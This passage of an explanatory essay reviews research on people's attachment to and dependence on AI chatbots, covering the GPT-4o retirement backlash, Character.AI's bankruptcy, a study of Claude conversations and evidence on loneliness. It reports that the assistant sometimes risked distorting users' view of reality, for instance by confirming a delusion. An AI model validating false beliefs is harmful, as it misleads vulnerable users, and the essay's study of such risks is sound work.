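One user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had a companion called Rui and felt that Rui was no longer himself without GPT-4o. ChatGPT still worked and could still answer to that name, so the user had evidently become attached to the way GPT-4o replied. Someone who only wanted a chatbot to talk to would probably have minded much less.

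Not all complaints about losing GPT-4o show attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning", but also English-speaking users who complained only that the new model reasoned badly or performed unevenly. A writer who has spent months learning to get good drafts from GPT-4o has a practical reason to be angry when it disappears.

Many posts were also part of a campaign to bring the model back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the "Keep4o" movement by theme, and about a fifth were mainly about collective action or users' rights and AI governance. People who want a company to reverse a decision have a reason to describe their loss as strongly as they can, so the posts are a poor measure of how severe their grief was, even if the grief was real.

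The posts are an even poorer guide to how common such grief is. Suppose a million people lose access to a model and 1% of them, or 10,000, grieve. If half of those grieving post about it, and about one in a thousand of the others posts a complaint, there will be about 5,000 grieving posters and 1,000 others. Grieving users will then make up roughly five in six posters but only 1% of all users.

The same 5,000 grieving posts could also come from a much more attached population, in which 10% of users were grieving and only one in 20 of them posted. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to survey a random sample of users, ideally before and after the change. They should also survey them again a few months later, since someone who cries over a model in August may be content with its replacement by October.

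Character.AI users are the latest to face the possible loss of their characters, and perhaps their privacy. The platform's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which raised questions about what would happen to millions of users' private conversations, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction and that the service would keep running, so the loss has not occurred. No published study appears to have measured how users reacted to the threat.

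### Signs of dependence in real conversations

Chat logs include people who would not join a campaign or answer a survey. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team used Claude models to grade the conversations.

They mainly studied disempowerment, meaning holding false beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that don't fit one's own values. They also graded the severity of four conditions that might make it more likely, including attachment and reliance. Reliance is mild when someone checks with Claude out of habit but manages well without it, and severe when they say they can't get through the day without it. Attachment ranges from having pleasant routines with the AI to no longer knowing who one is without it.

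In some of the most extreme conversations, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limit, and dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful. This comes close to dependence as clinicians might understand it. In other conversations, people treated the AI as a husband or girlfriend, with anniversaries and a shared history, and in over half of these they explicitly said that the relationship was real rather than role-play.

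Severe cases were rare. Severe attachment and severe reliance each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was more common, at about one in 300. The AI risked severely distorting someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, an event that occurs in one of every 10,000 would happen 10,000 times a day.

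The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some people had clearly acted on what the AI gave them, including some who sent partners or relatives messages it had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

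These figures are approximate. Over 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but the scale had only four levels, and a "severe" grade could count as a match for a "moderate" one. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether a hundred conversations with signs of dependence came from a hundred people or from one, or whether anyone's dependence had grown.

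Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe signs of disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, especially vulnerability, also became more common. The signs increased even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise.

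People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they got used to it, which would be a kind of deepening trust. But the rise could also come from changes in who gives ratings and why. Suppose 95 of every 100 rated conversations are initially complaints about mistakes and five show signs of disempowerment. If better models reduce the complaints to 45, the same five conversations make up 10% of the total instead of 5%. The researchers consider this kind of explanation possible, and note that the rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models.

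Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were lower than average when they had acted against their own values, probably because many expressed regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average, which suggests they hadn't noticed. A company that relied on such ratings would have trouble detecting this kind of harm.

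### When lasting use helps

Long-term reliance on an AI can also leave people better off. The clearest evidence comes from practical tasks that people had found hard to do alone. The Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Alexa for nine months took her medicine after every reminder, and older adults walked more over a year with a virtual coach.

AI can also help people deal with one another. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the rest used AI for an unrelated task. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation. This benefit came from a single use, however, and people who rehearse every conversation might come to feel unable to speak without help.

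The evidence that AI companionship reduces loneliness for long is weaker. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, new users of a chatbot called Luda Lee became less lonely after two weeks and less socially anxious after four. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. But people may start talking to a chatbot when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. The Luda Lee study did not assign people at random, so it can't rule this out.

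Chatbots may do more for people who have few alternatives. The Canadian students who gained no more from a chatbot than from a journal were surrounded by possible friends. UBC reports that the chatbot did seem to ease their negative mood. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace proper meals. She also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may be more vulnerable to further isolation.

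How much people use a companion app may matter less than how they use it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use was among the factors that did. In the year-long Character.AI study, engagement at the start also had no significant direct link with later well-being.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found a similar contrast in a survey in Guangzhou, China. Older adults who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. Among these users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it. Because participants answered the survey only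 once, it cannot show whether dependence made people lonelier or lonelier people were more likely to become dependent.
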